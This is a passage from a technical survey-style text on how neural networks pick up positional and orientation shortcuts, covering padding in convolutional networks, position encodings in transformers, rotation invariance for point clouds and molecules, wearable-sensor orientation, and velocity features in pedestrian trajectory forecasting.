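With ordinary zero padding, the network answered by height rather than colour order in more than nine out of ten images where the two conflicted. Full convolution lets the filter slide off the edge of the image, so that every weight passes over every pixel and no response is lost. The two scores for the network with full convolution are equal, as they should be for an invariant network. Removing the shortcut lowered the score on the ordinary test by ten percentage points. Colour order completely determines the answer in these images, so the score fell because the intended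 rule was hard to learn, not because information was missing.

This result qualifies the claim that the convolutional network in the stars-and-moons experiment could not use location "by design". Averaging each filter's responses over the canvas does not necessarily discard location either. *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye* (2021) reports that position survives the averaging because networks encode it in which channels respond, where a channel is the output of one filter. If one channel responds only to objects near the top and another only to objects near the bottom, their averages show whether the object was near the top or the bottom.

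The edge of an image can influence a network's processing even in the middle of an ordinary photograph. Kayhan and van Gemert placed small pictures in the top left or bottom right of a black canvas and added a border of increasing width. A ResNet-18 could still distinguish the two positions with a border of 128 pixels. In a standard input of 224 by 224 pixels, no point is more than 112 pixels from an edge.

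The row without padding appears to conflict with *Position, Padding and Predictions* (Islam, Kowal and colleagues, 2021), which concludes that networks cannot encode position without padding. Both findings could be right. Without padding, a plain image produces the same response everywhere, so a read-out cannot recover position from it. But the filters pass over pixels near the edge less often. A filter with three weights covers the outermost pixel from one placement, the next pixel from two, and every pixel further in from three. A network can use this difference to ignore objects near one edge.

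Full convolution may not hide position in every image. The test images had black backgrounds that matched the zeros around them, but a photograph of a bright room has a visible boundary where the zeros begin. Full convolution still helped with photographs when data were scarce, raising a ResNet-50's accuracy from 26.4% to 31.1% with 50 training images for each of 1,000 classes. With the full training set, it made little difference to accuracy and increased training time by 15%.

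### A task that needs coordinates

The leaked information can be too crude for tasks that are about position. In *An intriguing failing of convolutional neural networks and the CoordConv solution*, Liu, Lehman and colleagues (2018) trained networks to take a pair of coordinates and light up the corresponding pixel on a 64 by 64 canvas, with 3,136 possible positions. In one version, they held back a random fifth of the positions for testing. In the other, they trained on three quadrants of the canvas and tested on the fourth.

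The best convolutional network had about 200,000 parameters and reached 86% on the random split after more than an hour of training. On the held-back corner, convolutional networks scored almost zero. Liu and colleagues then added two channels to the input, one for each pixel's row number and one for its column number. Networks with this addition, which they call CoordConv, scored 100% on both splits with 7,500 parameters and 10 to 20 seconds of training.

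The reverse task, reporting the coordinates of a single white pixel, gave a similar result. One convolutional network came within half a pixel on the random split but failed on the held-out corner. A smaller convolutional network was off by about five pixels in the corner and did poorly on the random split. A CoordConv network with 900 parameters did well on both splits.

These failures are compatible with the high correlations that Islam and colleagues found, because a map can rank pixels from left to right almost correctly and still be off by several pixels. Rough position is enough for the shortcut in the red and green images, which only required telling top from bottom, but not to identify an exact pixel.

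A network with CoordConv can learn to ignore position, because the layer is an ordinary convolution when the weights on the two extra channels are zero. Liu and colleagues present this flexibility as an advantage. On images like the red and green ones, however, the row number would directly indicate the answer, so the two channels that solved the coordinate task would make the shortcut easier to learn. In video games, where an object's position on the screen often matters, agents with CoordConv scored significantly higher in some games and never significantly lower.

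### Position encodings and vision transformers

A transformer processes a set of tokens, which are pieces of text or small patches of an image. For each token, a component called an attention head scores the others for relevance, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and uses them to average the tokens' information. Shuffling the tokens would leave this average unchanged, so engineers usually add a position encoding.

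An absolute encoding gives each place in the sequence its own vector and adds it to the token there. If the network learns these vectors, it stores them in a table with one row per position. *Structural Self-Supervised Objectives for Transformers* (2023) notes that the engineer has to fix the maximum length of such a table in advance. The language model BERT uses one.

A relative encoding makes the attention score depend on the distance between two tokens, so the network in effect measures positions from the token it is processing. The rotary method, RoPE, rotates each token's vector by an angle proportional to its position. At 10° per position, tokens at positions 3 and 5 turn by 30° and 50°, and tokens at positions 103 and 105 turn by 1,030° and 1,050°. The score depends on the difference, which is 20° in both cases. In practice, RoPE rotates different parts of the vector at different rates.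 Another method, ALiBi, subtracts a penalty from the score that grows with distance.

Position also leaks into the features of vision transformers. *What DINO saw* (2026) examines DINO, a family of networks that produce general-purpose image features. It cites earlier work that found artefacts in such features that were largely unrelated to the image's content and resembled the network's response to an all-zero input, much like finding position in a black image. The first two generations of DINO used learned absolute encodings, and the third switched to RoPE, apparently to stop position leaking into the features. *What DINO saw* favours ALiBi for reducing the bias.

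The edge of an image still provides information about position under a relative encoding. A patch in the leftmost column has no patches to its left, and a network could in principle detect that, just as a convolutional network detects padding.

*Learning to Adapt to Position Bias in Vision Transformer Classifiers* (2025) reports that position information improves accuracy on classification datasets where location is related to the class, but not on others. Photographers tend to put sofas low in the frame and the sky high, and a classifier may reasonably use that. But choosing a position encoding by held-out accuracy has the same drawback as it did for the sloppy swipes, because it keeps absolute position in the datasets where it could be a shortcut.

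### Learned positions beyond the training length

The meaning of a sentence rarely depends on how many words came before it. *The Curious Case of Absolute Position Embeddings* (2022) tested whether language models with learned absolute position encodings perform as well when the position numbers for a sentence start later than zero. Performance dropped noticeably across several model families and sizes even though the words were the same, so the models had come to depend on where the numbering started.

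In *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize*, Singh, Mishra and Raut (2026) studied a related failure in a model with one layer and one attention head, small enough to analyse exactly. Each input was a random sequence drawn from 20 possible tokens, and the task was to copy the token K places before the last one. They trained the model on sequences of 8 to 16 tokens and tested it on sequences of up to 48. Random guessing would be 5% accurate.

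With K = 1, both encodings gave 100% accuracy at the training lengths. At longer lengths, accuracy fell immediately to about 7% with learned absolute positions, but declined gradually with RoPE, reaching 83% at 48 tokens. With K = 2, accuracy with RoPE stayed at 100%.

Singh and colleagues explain the collapse with a result they call position pinning. Let p₀, p₁, p₂, … be the learned position vectors, and let M be the longest training length. The vectors from p_M onwards never appear in training, so the training error doesn't depend on them. They keep their random starting values, or shrink towards zero if training penalises large weights. In a test sequence longer than M + K, both the last token and the token it should copy have untrained vectors. With M = 16, K = 2 and a sequence of 20 tokens, the head has to look from position 19 to position 17, but it has learned nothing about positions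 after 15.

The head therefore attends to a fixed place within the training range. For K = 2 and the strongest weight penalty tried, this place was on average position 12.7, close to the target's position in the longest training sequences, 13. Without the penalty, the average was 7.3. Accuracy was between 8% and 10% in both cases.

Part of the rule is missing here because training never set the numbers it uses, whereas the network in the red and green example had learned a complete rule that gave the wrong answer when the pairing changed.

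That difference explains why another remedy works without a change of coordinates. If an engineer numbers the positions in short training sequences with indices drawn at random from a larger range, the later position vectors also appear in training. Singh and colleagues cite earlier work in which this restored performance on long sequences. Stretching the table of vectors, rescaling the indices or reusing the last trained vector after training all left accuracy at chance. Stretching and rescaling also distort the distances that the task depends on.

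RoPE preserves the rule, but its accuracy can still decline because longer sequences dilute the attention. The weights have to add up to 1, so each extra token takes a little weight from the target. If the other tokens attract on average a fraction r as much weight as the target, the target's share in a sequence of length L is

1 / (1 + (L − 1)·r)

With r = 0.01, this share falls from 87% at 16 tokens to 68% at 48.

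A relative encoding is not enough by itself either. ALiBi copied the adjacent token correctly about 97% of the time but the token two places back only 11% to 13% of the time, because its penalty always favours nearer tokens. When Singh and colleagues removed the step that makes the weights add up to 1, a RoPE model was still 96% accurate at training lengths for K = 2, but its accuracy fell to 7% at 48 tokens. The model's scores still depended only on distance, but training had not constrained them at distances it never covered.

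### Targets at a fixed position

The ranking reverses when the answer is at a fixed place in the sequence. In *A Positional Realizability Theory of Length Generalization in Single-Head Attention*, Han, Chai and Wang (2026) trained small transformers on sequences of up to 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 12. For each token in the query region, the model had to attend either to the previous token or to the token at a fixed position, counting from zero. The table shows the accuracy of models with one layer and one head on the new positions in sequences of 60 tokens.

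| Target | Learned absolute | RoPE |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 8% | 87% |
| Position 2 | 100% | 15% |
| Position 5 | 100% | 16% |

With RoPE, the model did not learn the fixed positions even at the training lengths, where its accuracy was 31% for position 2 and 20% for position 5. Position 2 is eight places back from token 10 and 48 places back from token 50. A head whose score depends only on distance, and peaks at one distance, cannot track a target that keeps getting farther away. Han and colleagues prove that such a head succeeds on ever longer sequences only if nearly all the new tokens have their targets at the same distance.

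The absolute encoding succeeded partly because Han and colleagues gave every token after position 19 the same vector as position 19. The head had learned in training to attend from position 19 to position 2, so all later tokens also attended to position 2. Sharing one vector makes the previous-token task fail, because the head cannot distinguish the preceding token from the others near the end of a long sequence. Sinusoidal encodings, which compute an absolute vector for any position from a formula, also scored at least 98% on both fixed positions at this length.

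These results match the general limit on invariant models, since the signal here is absolute position. Neither kind of encoding solved a third type of task, in which the distance to the target grew with sequence length. RoPE scored 10% when the target was half the sequence length back.

### The causal mask as an edge

Language models that generate text use a causal mask, which lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Without it, a model in training could copy the next token instead of predicting it. The mask also marks the start of the text, much as padding marks the border of an image.

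Suppose a head gives higher scores to more distant tokens. Token 10 can attend at most 10 places back and token 50 at most 50, so both attend to position 0. The head has found a fixed absolute position using only distance. This method cannot find position 2 or 5, because more distant tokens are always available, which is why Han and colleagues included those two positions in their study.

The causal mask can distinguish the first token even in a model with no position encoding. The first token can attend only to itself, so its attention average includes one token, while every later token's average can also include earlier tokens. A second layer could detect that difference.

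In the experiments, training did not always find such a solution, even when one was available. A RoPE model with one layer and one head scored 13% on the first-token task at length 30. With no positional encoding, a one-layer model scored 16% at length 60, but a model with two layers and four heads scored 100%. RoPE models averaged 83% with two layers and 100% with four layers. Han and colleagues attribute the improvement with depth to the use of token content and recency, which their single-head theory leaves out.

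A relative encoding therefore guarantees less for a whole language model than it does for one attention score. Adding a paragraph at the start of a document leaves the distances between the later words unchanged but increases their distances from the first token. A model that uses distance from the first token can still depend on absolute position, much as the CoinRun agent could still head for the end wall.

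### From small models to large ones

Some of the small-model findings also hold in slightly larger models. Singh and colleagues trained a transformer with two layers and four heads to copy, at every position, the token three places back. After training on sequences of at most 16 tokens, the model scored 100% at length 48 with RoPE and 37% with a learned absolute encoding. With the absolute encoding, it was still accurate on roughly the first 16 positions, a third of the sequence, and performed at chance on the rest.

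A failure in a single head is weak evidence that a large model will fail, because extra heads and layers offer ways around the impossibility results. Han and colleagues' theory scores each combination of task and encoding to predict success on longer sequences. Among tasks the models could learn, the correlation between predicted and actual success was 0.90 with one layer and one head. With two layers and four heads, it was 0.31, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The theory's positive predictions were much more reliable, since 94% of the results it rated highly were successes in the larger model.

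Both studies used artificial sequences, whereas *The Curious Case of Absolute Position Embeddings* found dependence on the starting position in models trained on real language. Singh and colleagues point out that large models using RoPE, a relative encoding, also get worse beyond their training length, which has led engineers to rescale the positions. They suggest dilution as a cause. In their small model, dividing the same width among four heads instead of one reduced the highest attention weight at 48 tokens from 0.69 to 0.30, so the rate of decline depends on both the architecture and the encoding.

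## Rotation tests on 3D shapes, molecules and worn sensors

A 3D scanner records an object as a point cloud, a list of points on its surface with three coordinates each. Turning the object changes the coordinates but not the shape. To test whether a network depends on orientation, researchers train it on objects that all stand the same way up and then test it on objects turned at random. Most use ModelNet40, a set of 12,311 computer models of 40 kinds of object, including bathtubs, guitars and cars.

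### Accuracy on rotated objects

*A Closer Look at Rotation-invariant Deep Point Cloud Analysis* (Li, Fujiwara and colleagues, 2021) compared published networks with its own method in three versions of this test. In the table, "upright" objects are turned only about the vertical axis, while "rotated" objects can be turned to any orientation.

| Network | Upright training, upright test | Upright training, rotated test | Rotated training, rotated test |
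|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 88.5% | 16.4% | 70.5% |
| DGCNN | 92.2% | 20.6% | 81.1% |
| RIConv | 86.5% | 86.4% | 86.4% |
| Li and colleagues' method | 91.6% | 91.6% | 91.6% |

PointNet analyses each point separately and then combines the results, while DGCNN also compares each point with its neighbours. Both receive raw coordinates, and both failed on most rotated objects when trained on upright ones. Training on rotated objects helped, but left them 11 to 18 percentage points below their upright scores. RIConv instead receives distances and angles between neighbouring points, which don't change when the object turns, so its accuracy hardly varied.

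On upright objects, RIConv was 5.7 points less accurate than DGCNN. Li and colleagues attribute this to RIConv's hand-designed distances and angles, which lose some information about the shape. Their own method turns each object to a standard pose and gives the full coordinates to DGCNN, which reduced the gap to 0.6 points when they averaged 24 runs of the network for each object. With a single run, the method scored 90.2%.

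The pattern was similar on ScanObjectNN, a set of 2,890 scans of real indoor objects with noise, holes and pieces of background. DGCNN's accuracy fell from 87.3% on the original scans to 17.7% on rotated ones, while Li and colleagues' method scored 86.7% on both.

### Principal axes and the 24 poses

Li and colleagues find the standard pose by principal component analysis, which computes the directions in which the points spread out. For n points Pᵢ with mean P̄, the computer forms the matrix

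C = (1/n)·Σ (Pᵢ − P̄)(Pᵢ − P̄)ᵀ

The eigenvectors of C are three perpendicular directions called the principal axes, and its eigenvalues measure the spread along each axis. Let the rows of P be the centred points and the columns of E the principal axes. The aligned cloud is then PE. If a rotation R turns the object, the points become PRᵀ and the axes become RE, so the aligned cloud is

PRᵀ·RE = PE

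and the rotation has cancelled out.

Either end of each axis can be positive, which gives four poses if mirror images are excluded. Li and colleagues point out that the order of the axes is also ambiguous. Programs usually sort the axes by spread, but a tall bookcase is longest vertically and a low, wide one is longest horizontally, so sorting would lay one on its side relative to the other. The axes can be ordered in six ways, with four poses for each order, making 24 poses in total.

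*A general framework for rotation invariant point cloud analysis* (2024) counts only four poses because it keeps the axes sorted by spread. Those four are enough to remove the rotation of a single object if its spread differs along all three axes. The other 20 poses matter when a network has to compare different objects of the same kind.

To handle the ambiguity, Li and colleagues added a small network called a pose selector. It takes in all 24 versions of the object and gives them weights that add up to 1. DGCNN receives the weighted sum of the 24 point clouds. Li and colleagues also tested rules that reduce the number of candidate poses.

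| Candidate poses | Accuracy on ModelNet40 |
|---|---|
| 1, with order and signs fixed by rules | 87.2% |
| 4, with the order fixed | 89.5% |
| 8, with the order fixed and mirror images included | 89.2% |
| 6, with the signs fixed | 90.3% |
| All 24 | 91.6% |
| The dataset's own alignment, for comparison | 92.9% |

All five versions of the method remove the object's original rotation, so the 4.4-point gap between the worst and the best reflects how well each version lines up similar objects. A mathematically invariant rule can still make the task harder than necessary if it lines them up poorly.

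The pose selector itself contributed little. A DGCNN without it scored 91.3% by training on a random one of the 24 poses and averaging its outputs over all of them. *Local-consistent Transformation Learning for Rotation-invariant Point Cloud Analysis* (2024) argues that blending poses requires extensive augmentation and does not fully remove the ambiguity. The difference between one run and 24 partly supports this criticism. The runs differ only in the order in which the selector receives the poses, so a single answer evidently still depends on that order.

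*Robust Point Cloud Reinforcement Learning via PCA-Based Canonicalization* (2025) chooses the signs of the principal axes by scoring how asymmetric the cloud is along each one, and proves that shifts and rotations don't affect the resulting pose. When an object is nearly symmetric, the score barely distinguishes an axis's two directions. Dym and colleagues' impossibility result also means that, under any such rule, a small change in some clouds can abruptly change the pose.

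Alignment works best for objects with perpendicular planes of symmetry, such as tables and bathtubs, because the direction perpendicular to a symmetry plane is always a principal axis. It works badly for the stairs in ModelNet40, which vary so much in shape that their aligned poses are effectively random.

Noise can also move the axes. Chowdhury, Pratamasunu and Fukui (2026), in *Do We Still Need Rotation-Invariant Architectures?*, tested five ordinary networks on aligned objects without retraining the networks. Average accuracy on noisy objects fell from 68.3% to 52.7%, which they attribute to noise disturbing the axes. However, accuracy on clean objects fell slightly more, from 91.3% to 73.7%, so most of the loss probably has another cause, such as the unfamiliar poses. In contrast, Li and colleagues got their good results on real scans with a network trained on aligned objects.

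### Detecting a preferred orientation

A network might fail on rotated objects because it learned to tell categories apart by their orientation, or only because it never saw objects in those orientations during training. The first explanation requires the training data to have preferred orientations that differ between categories. *To Augment or Not to Augment?* (Lawrence, Hofgard and colleagues, 2025) develops ways to measure this.

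One way to test whether a dataset has a preferred orientation is to rotate a random half of the examples and train a small network to recognise which ones were rotated. If the dataset has no preferred orientation, the network can only guess and scores about 50% on new examples. If every example has the same orientation, the score can approach 100%.

The maximum is lower when there are only a few possible rotations. With r orientations, of which orientation i makes up a share θᵢ of the original data, the best possible score is

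1 − ½·Σ min(1/r, θᵢ)

For upright images and quarter turns, this is 87.5%, because a quarter of the random turns leave the image unchanged. If half the images were upright and half upside down, it would be 75%.

The network scored 86.9% on handwritten digits, close to the maximum for quarter turns, and 93.9% on ModelNet40, where earlier researchers had aligned the objects. More surprisingly, it scored 89.7% on QM7b and 98.3% on QM9, two sets of small organic molecules, even though a molecule has no natural way up. The software that generated QM9's coordinates has options that align molecules by default, so the preferred orientation probably comes from how someone prepared the data. In OC20, a set of molecules on catalyst surfaces, the preferred orientation probably comes from laying the surfaces in the horizontal plane.

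The same method works for other arbitrary choices, such as the order in which a text description lists a crystal's atoms. When Lawrence and colleagues shuffled this order, a language model recognised the shuffled descriptions with 95% accuracy. Earlier researchers had found that training on shuffled copies made generated crystals worse, although the order has no physical meaning.

### When orientation helps prediction

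A preferred orientation helps prediction only if it is related to the labels. Lawrence and colleagues test this by having an untrained equivariant network assign an orientation to each example, then training a second model to predict the label from that orientation alone. They repeat the test on randomly rotated examples. On ModelNet40, accuracy was 12.5% with the original orientations and 8.9% with random ones. For three properties of the QM9 molecules, the original orientations reduced the error by only 2% to 5%.

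The ModelNet40 result is evidence that orientation can help identify an object, though it doesn't prove that tables and chairs stand at different angles. The orientation that the untrained network selects depends partly on the object's shape, so when all the objects are upright, that orientation can reveal something about the shape. Random rotation hides this information.

Training on rotated copies reduced accuracy on upright ModelNet40 objects from 78.1% to 62.0%, but it improved predictions on QM7b. The QM7b task was to predict a molecule's dipole moment, which is the direction and strength of its charge imbalance. Training on rotated copies reduced the average error from 0.100 to 0.052 atomic units, and an equivariant network reduced it further, to 0.041. The QM7b test molecules kept their preferred orientation, so this improvement did not depend on rotating the test data.

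To confirm that the labels matter, Lawrence and colleagues rotated every QM7b molecule so that its dipole moment pointed along the same axis. An ordinary network then did better than an equivariant one because it could predict the same direction for every molecule. This shortcut would be useless on real measurements, where nobody knows the dipole moment in advance.

Rotated copies may help with aligned molecules because small groups of atoms occur at many angles even when the molecules themselves are aligned. A network that recognises a group at any angle can reuse what it has learned across those angles. Consistent with this, the test for preferred orientation scored only 65.9% on small neighbourhoods of atoms in QM9. But it also scored only 55.6% on groups of ten neighbouring points from ModelNet40, where rotated copies reduced accuracy, so variety in local orientation can't be the whole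 explanation.

Lawrence and colleagues also prove that ignoring orientation can help or hurt even when the true answer does not depend on it. They consider linear regression with n examples and d features, of which d₀ do not change under rotation. If the label noise has variance σ² and n > d + 1, the expected error is σ²·d/(n − d − 1) for ordinary training and σ²·d₀/(n − d₀ − 1) for training on all rotated copies. With 100 examples and 50 features, 10 of them unchanging, training on the copies reduces the error from about 1.02σ² to about 0.11σ². When there are more features than examples, as in many large networks, the copies can increase the error. This happens when a feature that depends on orientation is strongly correlated with one that does not, because the copies prevent the model from using the orientation-dependent feature.

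These measurements don't determine whether an orientation cue is harmful, because that depends on where people will use the model. Gravity keeps most chairs upright, so a household robot can reasonably use their orientation, but a robot that sorts discarded furniture can't. An orientation imposed by software disappears when another laboratory uses different software.

Lawrence and colleagues' accuracies on ModelNet40 give a rough estimate of how common rotated objects must be before training on rotated copies improves overall accuracy. The network trained only on upright objects scored 78.1% on upright objects and 16.9% on rotated ones, while the one trained on rotated copies scored about 62% on both. If a share q of future objects were randomly rotated, the first network would score 78.1 − 61.2q percent, so the second would be better once q exceeded about 26%. The threshold for Li and colleagues'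 method would be much lower, because it lost only 0.6 points on upright objects.

### Built-in invariance against rotated copies

An engineer can remove orientation as a cue by building rotation invariance into the network or by training an ordinary network on rotated copies of the data, which is a form of data augmentation. Built-in invariance holds exactly at every angle. Augmentation works with any network, but the network has to learn the invariance from examples.

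Chowdhury and colleagues compared ten networks on ten ModelNet40 categories, with only 45 training objects in each. They trained each network normally, then again from scratch with an extra penalty when its internal description of an object differed from that of a rotated, noisy or partly hidden copy. They tested the networks on a separate benchmark with 15 kinds of damage to the point clouds. With the penalty, the best ordinary network and the best invariant network, RIConv++, had average accuracies within 2.5 points of each other in each of three training runs.

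Training with the extra penalty also largely removed RIConv++'s sensitivity to noise, which disturbs the small local axes this invariant network relies on. With normal training, random noise of 5% of the object's radius reduced its accuracy to 30.3%, compared with 84.7% for DGCNN. With the penalty, RIConv++ scored 83.0% and DGCNN 81.3%. The penalty did not work for RISurConv, a related invariant network, whose accuracy fell from 89.2% to 75.3% even on undamaged objects.

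Chowdhury and colleagues then retrained the five ordinary networks with a wider range of rotations and tested them in steps of 10° through full turns about four kinds of axis. Accuracy hardly varied with the angle, so the wider rotations had removed most of the dependence on orientation. But at this training budget, the networks were less accurate at nearly every angle than RIConv++, which is built to be rotation-invariant and so needs no rotated examples. The average gap was 3.7 points for PointMLP, the best ordinary network, and 10.4 points for PointNet++, the worst. Widening the rotations also reduced DGCNN's accuracy on upright objects from 95.0% to 84.7%.

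Studies disagree about whether that advantage lasts with more data. *Equivariance by Local Canonicalization* (2025) trained the same network on different fractions of QM9, once with built-in equivariance and once with random rotations as data augmentation. The equivariant version's error fell faster as the training data grew. With little data, the augmented version was sometimes better, which contradicts the common belief that built-in equivariance helps most when examples are scarce.

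*Turbulence teaches equivariance to neural networks* (2026) found that ordinary networks can learn rotational symmetry from data alone. The networks filled in fine detail in simulated turbulent flow. As the number of training samples grew, their outputs came closer to rotating with the inputs, even without rotated copies in the training data. The effect was stronger in the middle of the channel than near the wall. Eddies in the middle point in many directions, so the flow supplies rotated examples, whereas the wall imposes a preferred direction.

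These results are compatible, because a network can become nearly equivariant and still be less accurate than one with the symmetry built in. *Do we need equivariant models for molecule generation?* (2025) reviews earlier comparisons that also conflict. In one, equivariant networks had no advantage in classifying images. In another, they had a large advantage in labelling the parts of spherical images, which is a harder task. Larger ordinary networks and more data narrowed that gap but didn't close it. The advantage seems to depend on the task as much as on the amount of data or computing power.

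### Correcting the orientation of worn sensors

A phone's accelerometer measures acceleration along the phone's own three axes, so its readings depend on how the owner carries the phone. *Activity Recognition Invariant to Sensor Orientation with Wearable Motion Sensors* (Yurtman and Barshan, 2017) cites earlier work in which wearing a single sensor at the wrong angle reduced the accuracy of activity recognition by 20% to 25%.

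One correction rotates the readings into an earth frame, whose vertical axis follows gravity. Over a long enough period a person's movements roughly cancel out, so the average reading points along gravity. If ĝ is the unit vector in that direction, the vertical part of a reading a is a·ĝ and the horizontal part is a − (a·ĝ)ĝ. The table applies this to the same movement recorded by a phone in two positions. Values are in metres per second squared.

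| Quantity | Phone upright | Phone on its back |
|---|---|---|
| Average reading | (0, 9.8, 0) | (0, 0, 9.8) |
| One reading during the movement | (3, 11.8, 4) | (3, −4, 11.8) |
| Vertical part | 11.8 | 11.8 |
| Size of the horizontal part | 5 | 5 |
| Size of the whole reading | 12.8 | 12.8 |

An app that uses the last three rows can't tell the two positions apart, so it can't use them to separate walkers from cyclists.

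Gravity does not determine which horizontal direction is forward. Some systems use the horizontal direction with the most movement, which works on the chest or waist but not on limbs that swing independently. In one study that Yurtman and Barshan review, this raised accuracy from 80.6% to 86.4% for a phone in 16 possible pocket orientations. Other systems use a magnetometer to find north, which completes the earth frame but adds a possible shortcut, because a network could learn which way people walked during the recording.

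Yurtman and Barshan use quantities that do not depend on the sensor's frame, so they don't need to estimate it. They compute the size of each reading, the change between successive readings, and the change in that change, taking the size of all three vectors. They add six angles that describe how these vectors turn from one moment to the next. All nine numbers stay the same if the wearer mounts the sensor at a different angle, as long as it doesn't slip during the few seconds the program analyses.

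Their alternative finds the principal axes of each stretch of readings. The readings form a matrix V with one column per time step, which singular value decomposition splits into V = UΣWᵀ. A different mounting angle changes only U, so they discard U and keep ΣWᵀ. The signs of the axes remain ambiguous, as they do for point clouds.

Yurtman and Barshan tested both methods with four classifiers on five public datasets. Ordinary classifiers performed poorly when the sensors were wrongly oriented. With either transformation, the classifiers did nearly as well with sensors worn at any angle as an ordinary system did with correctly oriented sensors.

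The correction makes standing still and lying down harder to distinguish. A motionless sensor measures only gravity, so in both postures the size of the reading is 9.8 m/s² and all the changes and angles are zero. Rotating the readings into an earth frame doesn't help, because gravity is then vertical in both cases. A sensor with a known mounting angle could distinguish the postures by the direction of gravity. The correction removes this information because a single gravity reading can't show whether the person lay down or put the sensor on sideways. If the wearer stood still for a moment at the start, the program could measure later directions of gravity relative to that one, as long as the sensor did not slip.

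The nine numbers are also the same for a movement and its mirror image, such as a left turn and an equal right turn. An earth frame preserves the difference, because rotation about the vertical axis has opposite signs in the two turns.

Yurtman, Barshan and Fidan's later method, described in *Activity Recognition Invariant to Wearable Sensor Unit Orientation Using Differential Rotational Transformations* (2018), estimates the sensor's orientation at each moment, converts the readings to the earth frame, and adds data on the sensor's rotation from one moment to the next. The added data describe how a limb turns, but they are zero when the wearer is still, so standing and lying remain hard to tell apart.

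All of these methods assume that the sensor is on the right part of the body. In the earlier studies that Yurtman and Barshan review, systems lost 20% to 50% of their performance when sensors were in the wrong place as well as at the wrong angle. A sensor moved from the wrist to the elbow records a different movement, and rotating the axes cannot correct for that.

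## Transfer tests on recorded motion, positions against velocities

Adding a constant offset to every position leaves the velocities unchanged, so a network that receives velocities should depend less on where the recordings were made. The most direct check is to train on some places or people and test on others. Researchers have done this with pedestrians' paths, gestures that disturb Wi-Fi signals and hand movements decoded from brain activity. Velocities often transferred better, but in one of three brain datasets positions gave smaller errors, even for new people.

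### Why a pedestrian's position reveals the scene

A forecasting program observes a few seconds of someone's path and predicts the next few. Suppose all the training videos show one square, with a shop door 12 metres east and 5 metres north of the origin. Many people walking east turn left at (12, 3) to reach the door, so a network that receives positions can learn to predict a left turn there. This rule also works for new pedestrians in the same square, so an in-distribution test would not expose it. On another street, (12, 3) might be the middle of a road crossing, and the network would still predict a left turn.

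Many forecasters instead receive the differences between successive positions, called offsets. The network predicts further offsets, and the program adds them to the person's last known position. Since offsets don't show how far the person is from the door, the network cannot learn a rule about the position (12, 3).

Whether that is an advantage depends on the use. A camera fixed above the square always has the same door in view, so a forecast that accounts for it will be more accurate.

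### Forecasts for unfamiliar scenes

*An Evaluation of Trajectory Prediction Approaches and Notes on the TrajNet Benchmark* (Becker, Hug and colleagues, 2018) compares positions with the differences between successive positions on TrajNet, which combines several collections of pedestrian recordings. The test scenes differ from the training scenes, although one large collection, the Stanford Drone Dataset, supplied scenes for both. Each program receives eight positions covering 3.2 seconds and predicts the next 12, covering 4.8 seconds. The average error is the mean distance between the predicted and true positions over all 12 steps, and the final error is the distance at the last step.

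| Method | Average error, metres | Final error, metres |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line through the observed path | 0.429 | 1.359 |
| Linear network, positions | 0.491 | 1.592 |
| Linear network, differences | 0.407 | 1.384 |
| Non-linear network, differences | 1.024 | 3.181 |
| Best recurrent network (RED), differences | 0.364 | 1.229 |

For the linear network, switching from positions to differences reduced the average error by 17% and the final error by 13%. A linear network computes weighted sums of its inputs, and subtracting one position from another is a weighted sum, so the network given positions could in principle have learned the same rule as the one given differences, but it learned a worse one.

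That worse rule may not have been a location shortcut. Becker and colleagues stress that some test paths start outside the range of positions in the training data, where a network's output can be arbitrary, whereas walking speeds fall in much the same narrow range everywhere. A location shortcut is also less likely when the training data combine many scenes with different origins, because the point (12, 3) may be beside a door in one scene and on a lawn in another. The study does not report a test on familiar scenes, which would have helped to separate the explanations because a network that had memorised doors and pavements should do well there.

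The straight line is a hard baseline to beat. It assumes in effect that people keep walking at a constant velocity, and it uses no knowledge of any scene. The linear network with differences had an average error about 2 cm smaller than the straight line's and a final error about 2 cm larger, so using differences had mainly brought the network back to the level of a simple extrapolation. The non-linear network also received differences but did much worse than the straight line. Becker and colleagues attribute such results to networks greatly overestimating the speed of people who are walking slowly or standing still.

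RED, the best of their networks, reads the observed path one step at a time and was trained to predict smoothed paths. It predicts each future position relative to the last observed one, so an error in one prediction does not carry over to the next. Predicting the displacement between consecutive positions and adding these up worked about as well over this short period.

Becker and colleagues also show that the differences leave out the layout of the pavements. In one recording from the Stanford campus, a pedestrian walked towards an intersection without any sign of a turn, then turned there. All the methods tend to predict a roughly straight path in such a case. A map of the pavements would have shown that a turn was possible, but not whether the person would go left or right.

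### Direction of travel

Manh and Alaghband (2018) argue in *Scene-LSTM* that absolute positions tie a network to the layout of one scene. In their example, a network trained where people mostly walk horizontally across the picture fails in a scene where they walk vertically. They propose using differences between successive positions instead, but these still show the direction of travel, so they do not solve the problem in this example. If everyone in the training videos moves by (0.5, 0) or (−0.5, 0) at each step, the network has never seen a step of (0, 0.5).

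In *AMENet*, Cheng, Liao and colleagues (2020) give their network position differences and also rotate the training paths by random angles so that it does not learn only certain directions. They apply the same rotation to everyone present at the same time, which preserves the distances and angles between people.

Suppose that people walking east in one training scene often turn north. Rotating the scene a quarter turn anticlockwise makes the same people walk north and turn west. A network trained on many such rotated copies cannot associate the turn with a compass direction, but it can still learn that people tend to turn left. If that tendency is specific to one street, the network can still use it as a shortcut unless the engineer also adds mirrored copies.

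On TrajNet, which by then had 38 training scenes and 20 test scenes, AMENet had an average error of 0.356 metres and a final error of 1.183 metres, compared with 0.359 and 1.201 for RED on the same leaderboard. This small improvement doesn't show how much rotation helps, because AMENet also models how people and vehicles react to one another. When Cheng and colleagues removed that part, the average error on six scenes held back from the training set rose from 0.545 to 0.602 metres. They did not report a version without rotation or one that used positions.

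### Restoring knowledge of the scene

Scene-LSTM uses differences in position to describe how a person moves, and a separate component to describe the place. It divides the picture into 8 by 8 cells, and each cell has a memory of how earlier pedestrians moved there. The forecast for a person combines their recent movement with the memory of the cell they are in.

Manh and Alaghband trained this system on four videos and then on part of a fifth, always testing it on the second half of the fifth. As the share of the fifth video used in training rose from zero to half, the average error fell by 89% in one version of the system and by 68% in another. Two of the five videos show the same street, and for these a little extra training was enough.

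The final training and test data come from the same camera, so these gains show how much it helps to know the scene. They do not show that the system would work in an unfamiliar one. The study also does not test the same network with positions instead of differences, and it reports errors in units of picture size, which cannot be compared with TrajNet's errors in metres. Its design still suggests a way to limit the loss of location information when using velocity features. An engineer can keep location in a component that is retrained for each new scene, and use differences in the component that has to transfer.

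### The velocity profile of Widar3.0

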